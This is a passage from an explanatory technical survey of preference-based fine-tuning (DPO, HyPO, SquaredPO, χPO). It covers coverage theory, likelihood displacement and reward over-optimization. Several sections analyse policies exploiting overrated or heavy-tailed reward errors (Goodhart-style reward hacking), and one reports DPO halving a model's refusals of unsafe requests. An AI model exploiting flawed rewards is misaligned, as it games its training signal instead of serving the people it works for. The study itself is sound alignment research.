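For each possible response, "every policy" includes one that always writes it, so the reference policy must give each response a probability of at least 1/C_glo. The three-response example fails this condition because the reference policy gives one response a probability of 0, and 1/0 is not finite.

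Local coverage requires the same kind of bound, but only for policies whose average KL divergence from the reference is at most some limit K. Its constant, C_K, may depend on K. The example meets this condition because any policy with a finite KL must give the third response probability 0, and the ratios for the other two can't exceed 1/0.5 = 2.

DPO needs the global condition because its loss doesn't keep the policy within any KL limit. If global coverage holds, no response is so rare in the data that a large error on it would go undetected. Song and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the optimum is then at most a constant times C_glo · √ε.

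A method that computes the KL penalty on fresh samples directly penalises the missing response. If the policy produces that response 9.5% of the time, it appears in 9.5% of the samples, and each occurrence adds an enormous log-ratio to the penalty. Song and colleagues show that if the learned reward always lies between −R and R, the RLHF policy has a KL of at most 2R/β. Local coverage within that limit is then enough to bound the shortfall by a constant times C_K · √ε.

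Without the cap on the reward, RLHF would also fail on this example, because a reward model could give the third response an unlimited score. Song and colleagues justify the cap by noting that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit. They also show that DPO would have the same guarantee as RLHF if it considered only policies within the KL limit.

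For real models, both constants can be far too large to be useful. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁴⁹ possible texts of 53 tokens, the length of the longest summary in Song and colleagues' experiments. The global constant is at least that large.

The local constant is fragile too. If the third response's reference probability rises from zero to one in a billion, a policy with a KL of 0.5 can write it 3% of the time. The local constant then rises from 2 to about 31 million, while the global constant is a billion. The exact optimum for a capped reward has a tighter limit, because its density ratio can't exceed exp(2R/β). With R = 1, this limit is 7.4 at β = 1 but 485 million at β = 0.1. Fresh samples therefore help much less when β is small, which is one reason to replace the KL penalty with a chi-squared one.

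### Both responses lose probability

In practice, DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response. The rejected response's probability falls further, so the loss still decreases. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and define it as a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the loss also decreases.

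They reproduced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" over ten runs fell from 0.85 to 0.01, while that of "Yes" rose. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" moved probability to "Maybe", "No" and "Never". In some cases the shift was harmless. When the same model was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of the capitalised "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the main gains went to other spellings of the same word.

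The consequences can be serious in longer answers. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Some fall in probability is unavoidable. *MaPPO* (2025) describes an argument by Rafailov and co-authors that starts from the fact that the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses from the reference policy equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. If the preferred responses have the same distribution as the reference policy's output, their average log-probability must fall whenever the policy changes. Song and colleagues object that the reference policy more often writes both responses in a pair, so only the average over both must fall, and the preferred responses can still gain probability. At the optimum of the three-response example, the average log-ratio is −0.14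 over pairs that compare the two stored responses, but +0.13 for the preferred responses alone.

### Where the lost probability goes

In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tracked the combined probability of the two stored responses. Under DPO the combined probability fell steadily, and they conclude that the lost probability moved to responses outside the data.

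This conclusion needs care, because any particular long text is extremely unlikely to begin with. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, so reducing that to zero frees almost no probability for other responses. A falling log-probability is more useful as a sign that similar text is also becoming less likely.

Later measurements show that the gains go mainly to text the model was already likely to produce. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained a Pythia model with 410 million parameters on 5,000 of Anthropic's dialogue comparisons. The average log-probability fell by 11.90 for preferred responses (making them about 150,000 times less likely), by 26.35 for rejected ones, and by 27.55 for unrelated ones. It rose by 5.85 for the model's most likely output.

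*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern, which it calls the squeezing effect. Lowering the probability of a response that is already unlikely concentrates probability on the most likely outputs. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) saw a milder version in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, using the question "11 × 12 = ?". They took five correct answers as preferred and five wrong ones as rejected, leaving out the model's most likely answer. The correct answers gained probability and the wrong ones lost it, as intended, but the omitted answer also gained probability.

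The three-response construction allows any unseen response to gain probability, including one that the reference policy would never produce. In the squeezing experiments, by contrast, most alternatives lost probability and the responses the model already favoured became more likely.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of displacement to a few outlier tokens whose very low probability pulls down the likelihood of the whole response.

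### Similar pairs, the loss or the data

One gradient step shows how a preferred response can lose probability. Let g₊ and g₋ be the directions in parameter space that most quickly raise the log-probability of the winner and the loser. DPO moves the parameters along g₊ − g₋, so for a small step

change in log π(y₊) ≈ s · (‖g₊‖² − g₊ · g₋)

where s is a positive step size. The winner falls if g₊ · g₋ is greater than ‖g₊‖². For this to happen, the two directions must be similar and the loser's must be longer. If it is twice as long, any angle below 60 degrees is enough.

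Razin and colleagues attribute displacement to pairs of similar responses. "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, which largely cancels when training subtracts one from the other. The words that gain most are those that match what is left over, and "Yes" can be one of them. For longer responses, they measure similarity by summing the network's internal vectors for each response, taking the inner product of the two sums, and subtracting the squared length of the preferred response's sum. Removing the highest-scoring pairs largely prevented the loss of refusals, and did so better than adding a loss term that rewards imitating preferred responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also identifies similar pairs as an important cause, and finds displacement on both training and test data.

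Cho and colleagues blame the form of the loss, because DPO can minimise it by pushing the probability of the rejected response towards zero, whatever happens to the preferred response. They add that the slope of the loss with respect to the rejected probability grows without limit as that probability shrinks. This second point is weaker, because training adjusts logits rather than probabilities, and the derivative of the softmax cancels the growing factor.

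Mouiche and Bahi provide better evidence by changing the loss while keeping the model and data fixed. Of the methods in the table, DPO-Shift reduces the weight of the rejected response throughout training. Cal-DPO adds a fixed target for the implicit reward. Gate-DPO, their own method, reduces the weight of a rejected response only once it has become unlikely. All figures are changes in log-probability, and the margin is how much preferred responses gain over rejected ones.

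| Loss | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −27.55 | 14.45 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.07 | 14.81 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −7.82 | 8.48 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −3.02 | 7.77 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.17 | −1.42 | 8.48 |

The two explanations are complementary, because similarity makes g₊ · g₋ large, while the loss determines how strongly and for how long training pushes the rejected response down. Gate-DPO shrinks the g₋ term in the formula, which can make the chosen response's probability rise instead of fall, even when the two responses are similar.

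Offline data can't be the whole cause of displacement. Razin and colleagues' analysis and experiments include pairs that the starting model wrote itself, and displacement occurred with those pairs too. But those pairs were also fixed before training, so this doesn't show what would happen if new pairs were added throughout training.

Displacement probably does the most harm on tasks with few correct answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO reduced performance on mathematics and reasoning. When a correct solution to such a problem loses probability, a wrong one is likely to gain it, whereas a chat question usually has many other good answers that could gain it instead.

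### When a move to unseen responses is an improvement

If the best response is missing from the data, a good policy has to take probability away from the responses in the data. Song and colleagues argue that shared parameters can cause this shift, and illustrate it with another three-response example.

The three responses have feature vectors (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1). The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the reference policy generates each response with probability 1/3. The comparisons cover only the first two responses. Song and colleagues print the weights as 10 and 1, which would make the third, unseen response the worst. Their conclusion holds with the weights reversed, which gives rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10.

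The data then show that the second response beats the first by 4.5. The features change in the same way from the second response to the third, so a linear model predicts another gain of 4.5. At β = 1, the optimal policy produces the third response 98.9% of the time. The second falls from 33% to 1.1%, even though people prefer it in almost every stored comparison. This result is correct, although it counts as severe displacement by the usual definition.

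The formal condition is coverage of features instead of responses. The stored responses must vary in every direction of feature space that another policy might use. Because labels depend only on differences in reward, the responses within stored pairs must also differ in those directions. The reward must also be linear in the features. Suppose the features measure length, and people prefer medium summaries to short ones but hate long ones. The two stored responses would produce the same labels as they would under a linear reward, and the DPO policy would write the long summary, the worst response, 98.9% of the time.

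Song and colleagues also tested a larger case with 100 responses, 16 features and 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses. Both DPO and RLHF raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data, and lowered the probability of preferred responses that were. The rewards in this test were linear by design. Real networks also share parameters between responses, but the "No" and "Never" experiment shows that what they share may have little to do with what people want.

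### HyPO: fresh samples without fresh labels

Song and colleagues' remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on stored pairs and adds a penalty of λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref). At each step, the algorithm samples new responses from the current policy and compares their probabilities under the current and reference policies. Nobody labels the new responses, and no reward model scores them.

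On the Reddit summaries, Song and colleagues trained two Pythia models for one pass through the data and repeated each run with three random seeds. GPT-4 judged 600 summaries.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

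The gain for the smaller model is less certain, since win rates varied by about 2.5 points between seeds. The KL values are still large, so the local-coverage theorem offers no useful guarantee. The experiment also does not compare the two methods at the same KL. In OpenAI's simulated-labeller experiment, a KL penalty worked much like stopping early, so a shorter DPO run might have closed some of the gap here.

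For general chat, they trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2.0, HyPO won 32.2% of comparisons, against 30.9% for DPO and 25.3% for the original model. After a correction for length, the figures were 30.7%, 28.4% and 26.0%. But in this experiment HyPO also included a penalty on long responses, so the KL term may not account for all of the improvement. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, DPO lowered the original model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09.

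Sampling during training makes HyPO slower than DPO, with one pass taking 18 hours instead of 3. HyPO's win rate on summaries was also below published results for PPO, and Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better than DPO's implicit reward. Testing whether coverage explains the wider gap between online and offline training requires direct comparisons of the two.

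### SquaredPO: a loss that resists displacement

Changing the loss requires no extra sampling. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) begin with a flaw closely related to the three-response construction. They prove that the DPO loss follows from the usual objective and also from one that penalises changes to the policy only on the stored responses.

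In that second objective, each stored response adds a penalty proportional to t · log t, where t is its new probability divided by its reference probability. The penalty is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. If some unseen response has at least as high a reward as the stored ones, every stored response, including the winners, has at most 37% of its reference probability at the optimum. With only two stored responses per prompt, a better unseen one almost always exists.

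Pipano and colleagues call a penalty function displacement-resistant if its minimum is at t = 1 or above. Their method, SquaredPO, uses ½(log t)², which is lowest at t = 1. The resulting loss is the DPO loss with β replaced by β/t for each response, so the penalty gets stronger for any response that loses probability.

Suppose β = 0.01, the winner's probability stays fixed, and training continues until the loss assigns the stored label a probability of 95%. DPO has to lower the loser's log-probability by about 300. SquaredPO has to lower it by about 4.3, which leaves the loser at 1.4% of its reference probability.

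Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on the Reddit summaries, and GPT-4 compared 512 new summaries with those of the original model. χPO, the third method in the table, uses a chi-squared penalty.

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

Under DPO, 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three passes, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. After one pass, the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were nearly equal, at 29.2% for SquaredPO and 29.6% for DPO.

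SquaredPO clearly prevented the decline but barely improved on the original model. The form of the loss may explain why. The winner's contribution to the margin is β · (log t)/t, which peaks at t = e and then falls, so making a preferred response more than 2.7 times as likely as before does not increase its contribution further. That is a very small change for a whole summary. Pipano and colleagues did not tune the settings for SquaredPO, so better results may be possible. They prove that displacement resistance is necessary, but not that it is sufficient, and preferred responses still lost some probability in their experiments.

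## Four actions and a thin dataset: why the KL penalty can be too weak

A reward model can lead the policy to one of the worst responses even if it fits its comparisons as well as possible and the number of comparisons grows without limit. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove this in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, using an example with one prompt and four responses, which theory papers call actions.

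### One label for the weight that matters

Each of the four responses has two features, each 0 or 1, and its reward is a weighted sum of them, with true weights −1 and 0.1. Of the n comparisons in the dataset, n − 1 are between responses 1 and 2, one is between responses 2 and 3, and none include response 4, which has the highest reward.

| Response | Features | True reward | Learned reward if the single label goes wrong |
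|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Responses 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so comparing them thousands of times gives a precise estimate of the second weight but no evidence about the first. The only evidence about the first weight is one label comparing responses 2 and 3. Response 3 is better by 1, so people pick it 73% of the time and response 2 the other 27%. If the label favors response 2, the best-fitting first weight is the largest the example allows, about 1.36, and the two worst responses get the two highest learned rewards. A policy that always writes the response with the highest learned reward then writes response 1, which is worse than response 4 by 1.0.

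As n grows, the expected loss approaches 0.27. Zhu and colleagues use rougher figures in their proof, one step of which needs more than 500 comparisons, and state that the loss is at least 0.1.

More data doesn't help because every new comparison is between the same uninformative pair. If even 1% of the comparisons had been between responses 2 and 3, the first weight would eventually have become accurate as the dataset grew. The example therefore describes a dataset that grows without covering new pairs.

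The pessimistic method avoids this failure by keeping every setting of the weights that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and scoring each response by the lowest reward that any of these settings gives it. With high probability the true weights are among them, so response 1 scores at most −0.9 and response 2 at most −1. Response 3 scores 0. Response 4's reward depends only on the second weight, which is well measured, so its score is 0.1 minus an allowance that shrinks as 1/√n. Response 4 therefore scores highest once n is large enough, and Zhu and colleagues prove that the loss is at most a constant divided by √n.

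Preference labels measure only differences in reward, so a pessimistic estimate needs a zero point. Here it is response 3. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the features that appear most often in the data, but in their own example those belong to response 2, and following the advice would undo the result. Measured from response 2, response 1 is reliably better by 0.1, while the scores of responses 3 and 4 depend on the uncertain weight. The pessimistic policy would therefore choose response 1 and lose 1.0. Pessimism guards against doing much worse than a baseline, so the choice of baseline matters a great deal.

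Nobody can list all the neural network weight settings that fit the data. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for deviating from the reference policy serves a similar purpose in practice, and they see their analysis as a reason to use it. Huang and colleagues argue that the KL version of this penalty is too weak.

### Missing information or wasted information

Huang and colleagues ask whether over-optimization occurs because the comparisons contain too little information to find a good policy, in which case no algorithm can help, or because existing algorithms fail to use the information available. In the four-response example, the same dataset can produce a good or bad policy depending on the method, so the algorithm is at least sometimes the cause.

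Let V(π) be the average true reward of a policy π, with no penalty subtracted, and let π* be any policy we might hope to match. Suppose we want a method to produce a policy π̂ with V(π*) − V(π̂) at most ε.

Theorists call a guarantee all-policy if the amount of data needed grows with the worst coverage coefficient among all candidate policies, and single-policy if it grows only with C(π*). Even a method that only maximises the learned reward can have an all-policy guarantee. A single-policy guarantee holds for every choice of π* at once, including the reference policy. For the reference policy the coefficient is 1, so the tuned policy can't end up much worse than the model it started from. The guarantee is weak when π* relies on responses that the data lack, but no method could give a stronger one from the same comparisons.

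Pessimistic methods can achieve single-policy guarantees when people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Without that assumption, the data may lack the information needed for such a guarantee. Huang and colleagues consider preferences that may be cyclic, where the natural target is the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. They construct two problems in which the data cover this policy well, with a density ratio of at most 2. Any method must still have an average error of at least 1/8 on one of the two problems, however large the dataset, because checking a policy against every opponent also requires data on the opponents.

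### What the KL divergence leaves out

In the earlier example, the tuned policy writes a rare response half the time. We can vary how rare that response was before tuning.

| Frequency under the reference policy | Expected appearances in 10,000 stored pairs | KL divergence | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 200 | 1.6 | 25 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 3.9 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 6.2 | 250,000 |

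With each step down the table, the response has a hundredth as many labels, so the coverage coefficient rises a hundredfold. The KL divergence rises by only 2.3. A penalty proportional to the KL divergence therefore increases only slightly when the policy moves from a response with 200 labels to one that probably has none.

Huang and colleagues use another set of four responses to show how this can make DPO fail. The reference policy writes a safe response, with reward 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons, and one has reward 1 while the other has reward 0. A filler response with reward 0 takes up the remaining probability. The only unknown is which rare response has reward 1, so the learner has just two reward functions to choose between.

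With n = 10,000, there is a 13.5% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, so training can settle on the wrong one. At β = 0.01, the DPO policy for the wrong reward writes the worthless rare response almost every time, and its true reward is 0.5 lower than that of the safe response. Every response in the data loses probability, so the example also produces the displacement described in the previous section.

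A stronger penalty fixes this case. At β = 0.1, the policy writes the safe response 98% of the time. But Huang and colleagues add a second prompt on which the good response beats the others by only a small margin, and a strong penalty keeps the policy from committing to that response. With both prompts, no value of β makes DPO's loss shrink faster than 1/log n, whereas a better method can achieve 1/√n. Starting from 10,000 comparisons, a tenfold reduction in loss takes a million comparisons at the faster rate and 10⁴⁰ at the slower one.

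### A chi-squared penalty inside DPO

The coverage coefficient, which equals the chi-squared divergence plus 1, makes a better penalty. Suppose training maximises the average learned reward minus (β/2) · C(π), and let ε now be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward differences on stored pairs. By the earlier bound, the learned reward misjudges any policy's advantage over the reference policy by at most √C(π) · ε. Since π̂ scores at least as high as π* on the penalised objective,

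V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ √C(π*) · ε + (β/2) · C(π*) + [√C(π̂) · ε − (β/2) · C(π̂)]

Only the bracketed terms depend on the tuned policy. Their sum never exceeds ε²/(2β), however large C(π̂) becomes, because the penalty grows faster than the error it offsets. The remaining terms depend only on the coverage of π*, as a single-policy guarantee requires. Setting β = ε/√C(π*) makes the right-hand side 2 · √C(π*) · ε.

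A KL penalty produces no similar cancellation. Between the first and last rows of the table, √C rises from 5 to 500, while the KL divergence rises only from 1.6 to 6.2.

To build the new penalty into DPO, one has to solve for the reward again. Write t for π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. Huang and colleagues penalise half the chi-squared divergence plus the KL divergence, so for one prompt the objective is the average over the reference policy of

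t · r − β · (½(t − 1)² + t log t)

At the optimum, the slope with respect to t must be the same for every response, since probability can otherwise move from one response to another at a profit. That slope is r − β(t + log t), which gives

r(x, y) = β · (t + log t) + a constant for the prompt

The constant cancels between the two responses in a pair, as β log Z(x) did in DPO. The loss for a stored pair becomes

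−log σ( β(t₊ + log t₊) − β(t₋ + log t₋) )

Ordinary DPO has log t where this formula has t + log t, so the change takes one line of code. Huang and colleagues call the method χPO (chi-squared preference optimization). They also clip the difference inside σ, so no pair can imply an implausibly large reward gap.

The KL term is there only to keep the equation for the reward valid. Under a pure chi-squared penalty, the best policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the equation then fails for those responses. Even a small KL term prevents this, because log t falls without limit as t approaches zero. Huang and colleagues prove the same guarantee for any KL weight greater than 0 and up to 1.

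For responses that gain probability, the t term soon dominates, so t grows roughly in proportion to the reward rather than exponentially. Suppose all responses are equally good, but the learned reward overrates a 1-in-10,000 response by 1. At β = 0.1, the policy writes that response 69% of the time with the KL penalty alone and 0.09% of the time with the chi-squared term added. In the example with two rare responses, again with 10,000 comparisons and β = 0.01, the χPO policy writes the worthless one 0.24% of the time and loses about 0.001.

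χPO restrains responses just as much when their high scores are accurate. If the rare response really is better by 1, the χPO policy at β = 0.1 still produces it only 0.09% of the time. Lowering β to 0.001 raises that to about 10%.

The formal guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ and, for a suitably chosen β, reads

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ constant · B · exp(2R) · √(C(π*) · log(|Π|/δ) / n)

The true rewards lie between 0 and R, B bounds the differences between implicit rewards, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The proof assumes that both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, that the candidates include the best policy under the new penalty, and that training finds the exact minimum of the loss.

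The factor exp(2R) and the choice of β make the bound hard to use for a real model. The exp(2R) factor comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which the labels provide little evidence about how much better a response is when it almost always wins. A reward range of 3, at which the best response beats the worst 95% of the time, already gives a factor of 403. The ideal β depends on the coverage and true reward of the policies, which nobody knows in advance. Choosing β without this knowledge loosens the bound by a factor of √C(π*).

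### Reddit summaries under DPO and χPO

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on the Reddit summaries with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the model's summaries against a baseline. The figures are averages over three random seeds, with standard errors.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
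| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

The first row is the standard setup for DPO, where the two methods are too close to separate. They differ more with longer training or a weaker penalty. At β = 0.005, DPO's summaries almost never win, while χPO holds steady. But χPO can still over-optimize: at β = 0.05, it lost eight points between the second and fourth passes.

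Comparing the methods at equal β favors χPO, because the same β restrains the policy much more with the extra term. If a long response becomes 50 times as probable, its implicit reward at β = 0.05 rises by 0.2 under DPO and by 2.6 under χPO. The χPO policies did stay much closer to the reference policy in KL divergence. With the best setting for each method, the table shows 56.5% against 55.8%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that χPO tolerates badly chosen settings, but it provides no evidence that χPO produces better summaries than well-tuned DPO.

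### Why a supervised term may not be enough

In 2024, several groups proposed a simpler remedy that adds a supervised term to the DPO loss. The term rewards the policy for keeping a high probability on text that the reference policy generates. This idea also comes from pessimism, but Huang and colleagues show how its derivation loses the protection that pessimism provides.

The derivation starts with a two-player game. One player picks a policy, and the other then picks the reward function that makes the policy look worst, but is penalized if that function fits the comparisons badly. Choosing the policy that does best in this game is pessimistic in the same sense as Zhu and colleagues' method. Liu and co-authors proved that this approach has a single-policy guarantee for general classes of reward functions.

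That contest is hard to run with a language model, so the derivation reverses the order. The reward function comes first, and the policy then responds with the best answer to it. This is easy, because the best answer is the familiar π_opt for that reward, which we can call π_r. Its penalised advantage over the reference policy works out as

−β · average over y from π_ref of log(π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))

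The adversary minimizes this quantity by making π_r give high probability to the reference policy's text. Adding the penalty for a poor fit, which is the DPO loss, produces DPO with a supervised term.

Reversing the order is harmless if the class of reward functions is convex, meaning that the average of any two functions in the class is also in the class. Rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features have this property, and Cen and co-authors proved a single-policy guarantee for that case. Networks of a fixed size generally don't have it, because no single network of that size may be able to produce the average of two networks' outputs.

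The example with two rare responses shows why the average matters. When neither rare response is in the data, the two reward functions fit equally well. Their policies differ only in that the probabilities of the two rare responses are swapped, so the supervised term is also the same for both. No weight on that term can break the tie, and training may still end with the wrong reward. If the class also contained the average of the two functions, that average would value each rare response at 0.5, no more than the safe one. The supervised term would favour the average, and the resulting policy would nearly always write the safe response.

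Huang and colleagues prove that the supervised term fails here. For every weight and every β, the loss shrinks no faster than 1/log n. The proof uses a class of two reward functions and a tie that is broken unfavorably. It rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how often the problem arises with a large network, which can approximate many averages that a two-function class leaves out.

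### Fast rates for the penalised objective

Several newer results seem to contradict the claim that the KL penalty is too weak. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, prove that data covering a single policy can be enough to learn a KL-regularised objective faster than the usual 1/√n rate. Reducing the shortfall from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about ten times as much data, rather than a hundred times as much.

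Their shortfall, however, is in J(π), which includes the KL penalty. For this objective, the loss from an imperfect policy is

J(π_opt) − J(π̂) = β · KL(π̂ ‖ π_opt)

If the learned reward is off by a small amount e(y), the log-probabilities are off by e(y)/β, apart from a constant. The KL divergence between two similar policies is about half the variance of that difference. The loss in the KL-regularized objective is β times this divergence, or roughly the variance of e divided by 2β. Errors in a learned reward typically shrink as 1/√n, so this loss shrinks as 1/n. Average reward alone has no such curvature at its maximum, so its loss scales with the error itself rather than its square.

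The data still needs good coverage even though the error is squared. In the exact version of this argument, the squared error is averaged over a policy between π_opt and π̂, which may favour overrated responses with few labels. Zhao and colleagues therefore subtract an allowance for uncertainty from the learned reward before computing the policy. If the lowered reward never exceeds the true one, the badly misjudged responses are all underrated, and moving from π_opt towards π̂ makes them less likely. The average squared error is then largest under π_opt, so the data only needs to cover π_opt. They also prove that the amount of data must grow in proportion to this coverage. Their main theorems are for numerical rewards, but they extend the results to comparisons.

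They and Huang and colleagues agree that a KL penalty isn't enough without pessimism. But they measure loss differently, and a policy can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose the true reward of the 1-in-10,000 response is 1 higher than that of the rest. At β = 1, the exact optimum of J writes it only 0.027% of the time. This policy has no shortfall on J, but it earns almost 1 less than a policy that always writes the better response. Now suppose all responses are equally good, and a false advantage of 1 leads the policy to write the rare one 69% of the time at β = 0.1. The average reward doesn't change, but the shortfall on J is 0.57.

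An inequality connects the two standards. For any policy π*,

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ J(π_opt) − J(π̂) + β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref)

To get within ε of π* in reward alone, β has to shrink along with ε, or the last term stays too large. But the data needed for the fast rate grow as 1/(βε), which becomes 1/ε² when β is proportional to ε, so the fast rate no longer has an advantage.

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, locate the point where one rate gives way to the other. They assume S prompts, A possible responses to each, and a largest density ratio C between π_opt and π_ref. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss on J is

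S · A · C/(β · n) when β is above √(S · A · C/n), and √(S · A · C/n) when β is below it

They prove that no method can do better, again ignoring logarithmic factors. If S · A · C is 100 and there are 10,000 data points, the loss is about 0.01 at β = 1 and 0.1 at β = 0.1, and it stays at 0.1 for smaller β. These figures assume C is fixed, but for rewards between 0 and 1, C can be as large as exp(1/β), so in practice it tends to rise as β falls.

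Pessimism isn't necessary for a rate of 1/n. Ji and colleagues cite a 2025 method for comparisons that achieves this rate without it, but its bound has an extra factor of exp(1/β).

Fast rates also exist for other penalties. Under a chi-squared penalty, Zhao and colleagues need neither pessimism nor any coverage condition, because the penalty keeps both the learned policy and its target close to the reference policy. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) obtains a 1/n rate for KL(π_ref ‖ π), which reverses the two policies. Apart from a constant, this is the supervised term from the previous subsection. Its weakness is that it can stay finite when the policy gives probability to a response that has none under the reference policy. For the three-response policy that gave an unseen response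 9.5% of the probability, it is 0.24, while the usual KL divergence is infinite. The 2026 theorems therefore assume that the reference policy gives every response some probability. With a weak enough penalty, the slower 1/√n rate returns here as well.

If people will judge a language model by its answers, V is closer to what matters, and the fast rates overstate how quickly the model will improve. The fast rates are more relevant if staying close to the reference policy is valuable in itself, for instance because it preserves abilities that the comparisons didn't cover.

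### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

All of these guarantees assume a reward with a fixed range, so they don't cover the heavy-tailed errors that *Catastrophic Goodhart* studies. With such errors, the penalty can fail even when the KL divergence is small, as a numerical example shows.

Suppose that, for responses from the reference policy, the error in the learned reward exceeds any large value z with probability 1/z². About one response in 10¹² is then overrated by at least a million. If a policy writes such responses once in 10,000 samples and otherwise copies the reference policy, its average learned reward rises by at least 100. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is less than 0.002, and its true quality has hardly changed. With a light tail, where the probability of an error above z is exp(−z), the one-in-10¹² responses are overrated by about 28, and the same change in the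 policy raises the average learned reward by only about 0.003. The coverage coefficient is around 10,000 in both cases, so a chi-squared penalty would strongly discourage this change.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that when errors are light-tailed, relaxing the KL penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true quality. It also uses a search over text to measure the tails of existing reward models, and finds them consistent with light-tailed error. But heavy tails are common in other real-world quantities, so future sources of reward may have them.

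Clipping the reward to a fixed range prevents this failure, because no response can then be overrated by more than the width of the range. It doesn't help in the two four-response examples, where every reward already lies between −1 and 1 and the failures come from responses with one label or none.

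## Google DeepMind's comparison: the same labels with stored and with fresh responses

If a fixed dataset lacks the responses a policy moves towards, the policy could generate its own training responses instead, but it is less obvious that this helps when nobody supplies new labels. Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether it does in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They trained the same policy with the same loss, once on stored responses and once on fresh ones.

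### One loss and one set of human judgements

The experiment's four tasks were the Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, its harmlessness dialogues, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers. All the models came from T5, an older family of Google language models.

Tang and colleagues used a large model in place of human labellers, as OpenAI did in its simulated-labeller experiment. They trained this "golden" preference model, which had 11 billion parameters, on the human labels and used it to relabel every stored pair. A preference model takes two responses together and outputs the probability that the first is better, whereas a reward model scores each response alone.

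In the offline arm, a policy with 770 million parameters trained directly on the relabelled pairs. In the online arm, a "proxy" preference model of the same size first trained on those pairs. The policy then generated two new responses to each prompt, the proxy labelled one as preferred, and the policy trained on these new pairs before generating the next batch.

Both arms used the IPO loss, which for one pair is

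(β · m − ½)²

where m is the amount by which training has raised the winner's log-probability, minus the same amount for the loser. At β = 0.1, the standard setting, the loss reaches zero at m = 5, when the winner has become about 148 times as likely relative to the loser as it was at the start.

Before preference training, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the starting policy on both the preferred and the rejected response in every stored pair. This favored the offline arm because the stored responses then resembled what the starting policy wrote, which is often not true of real datasets.

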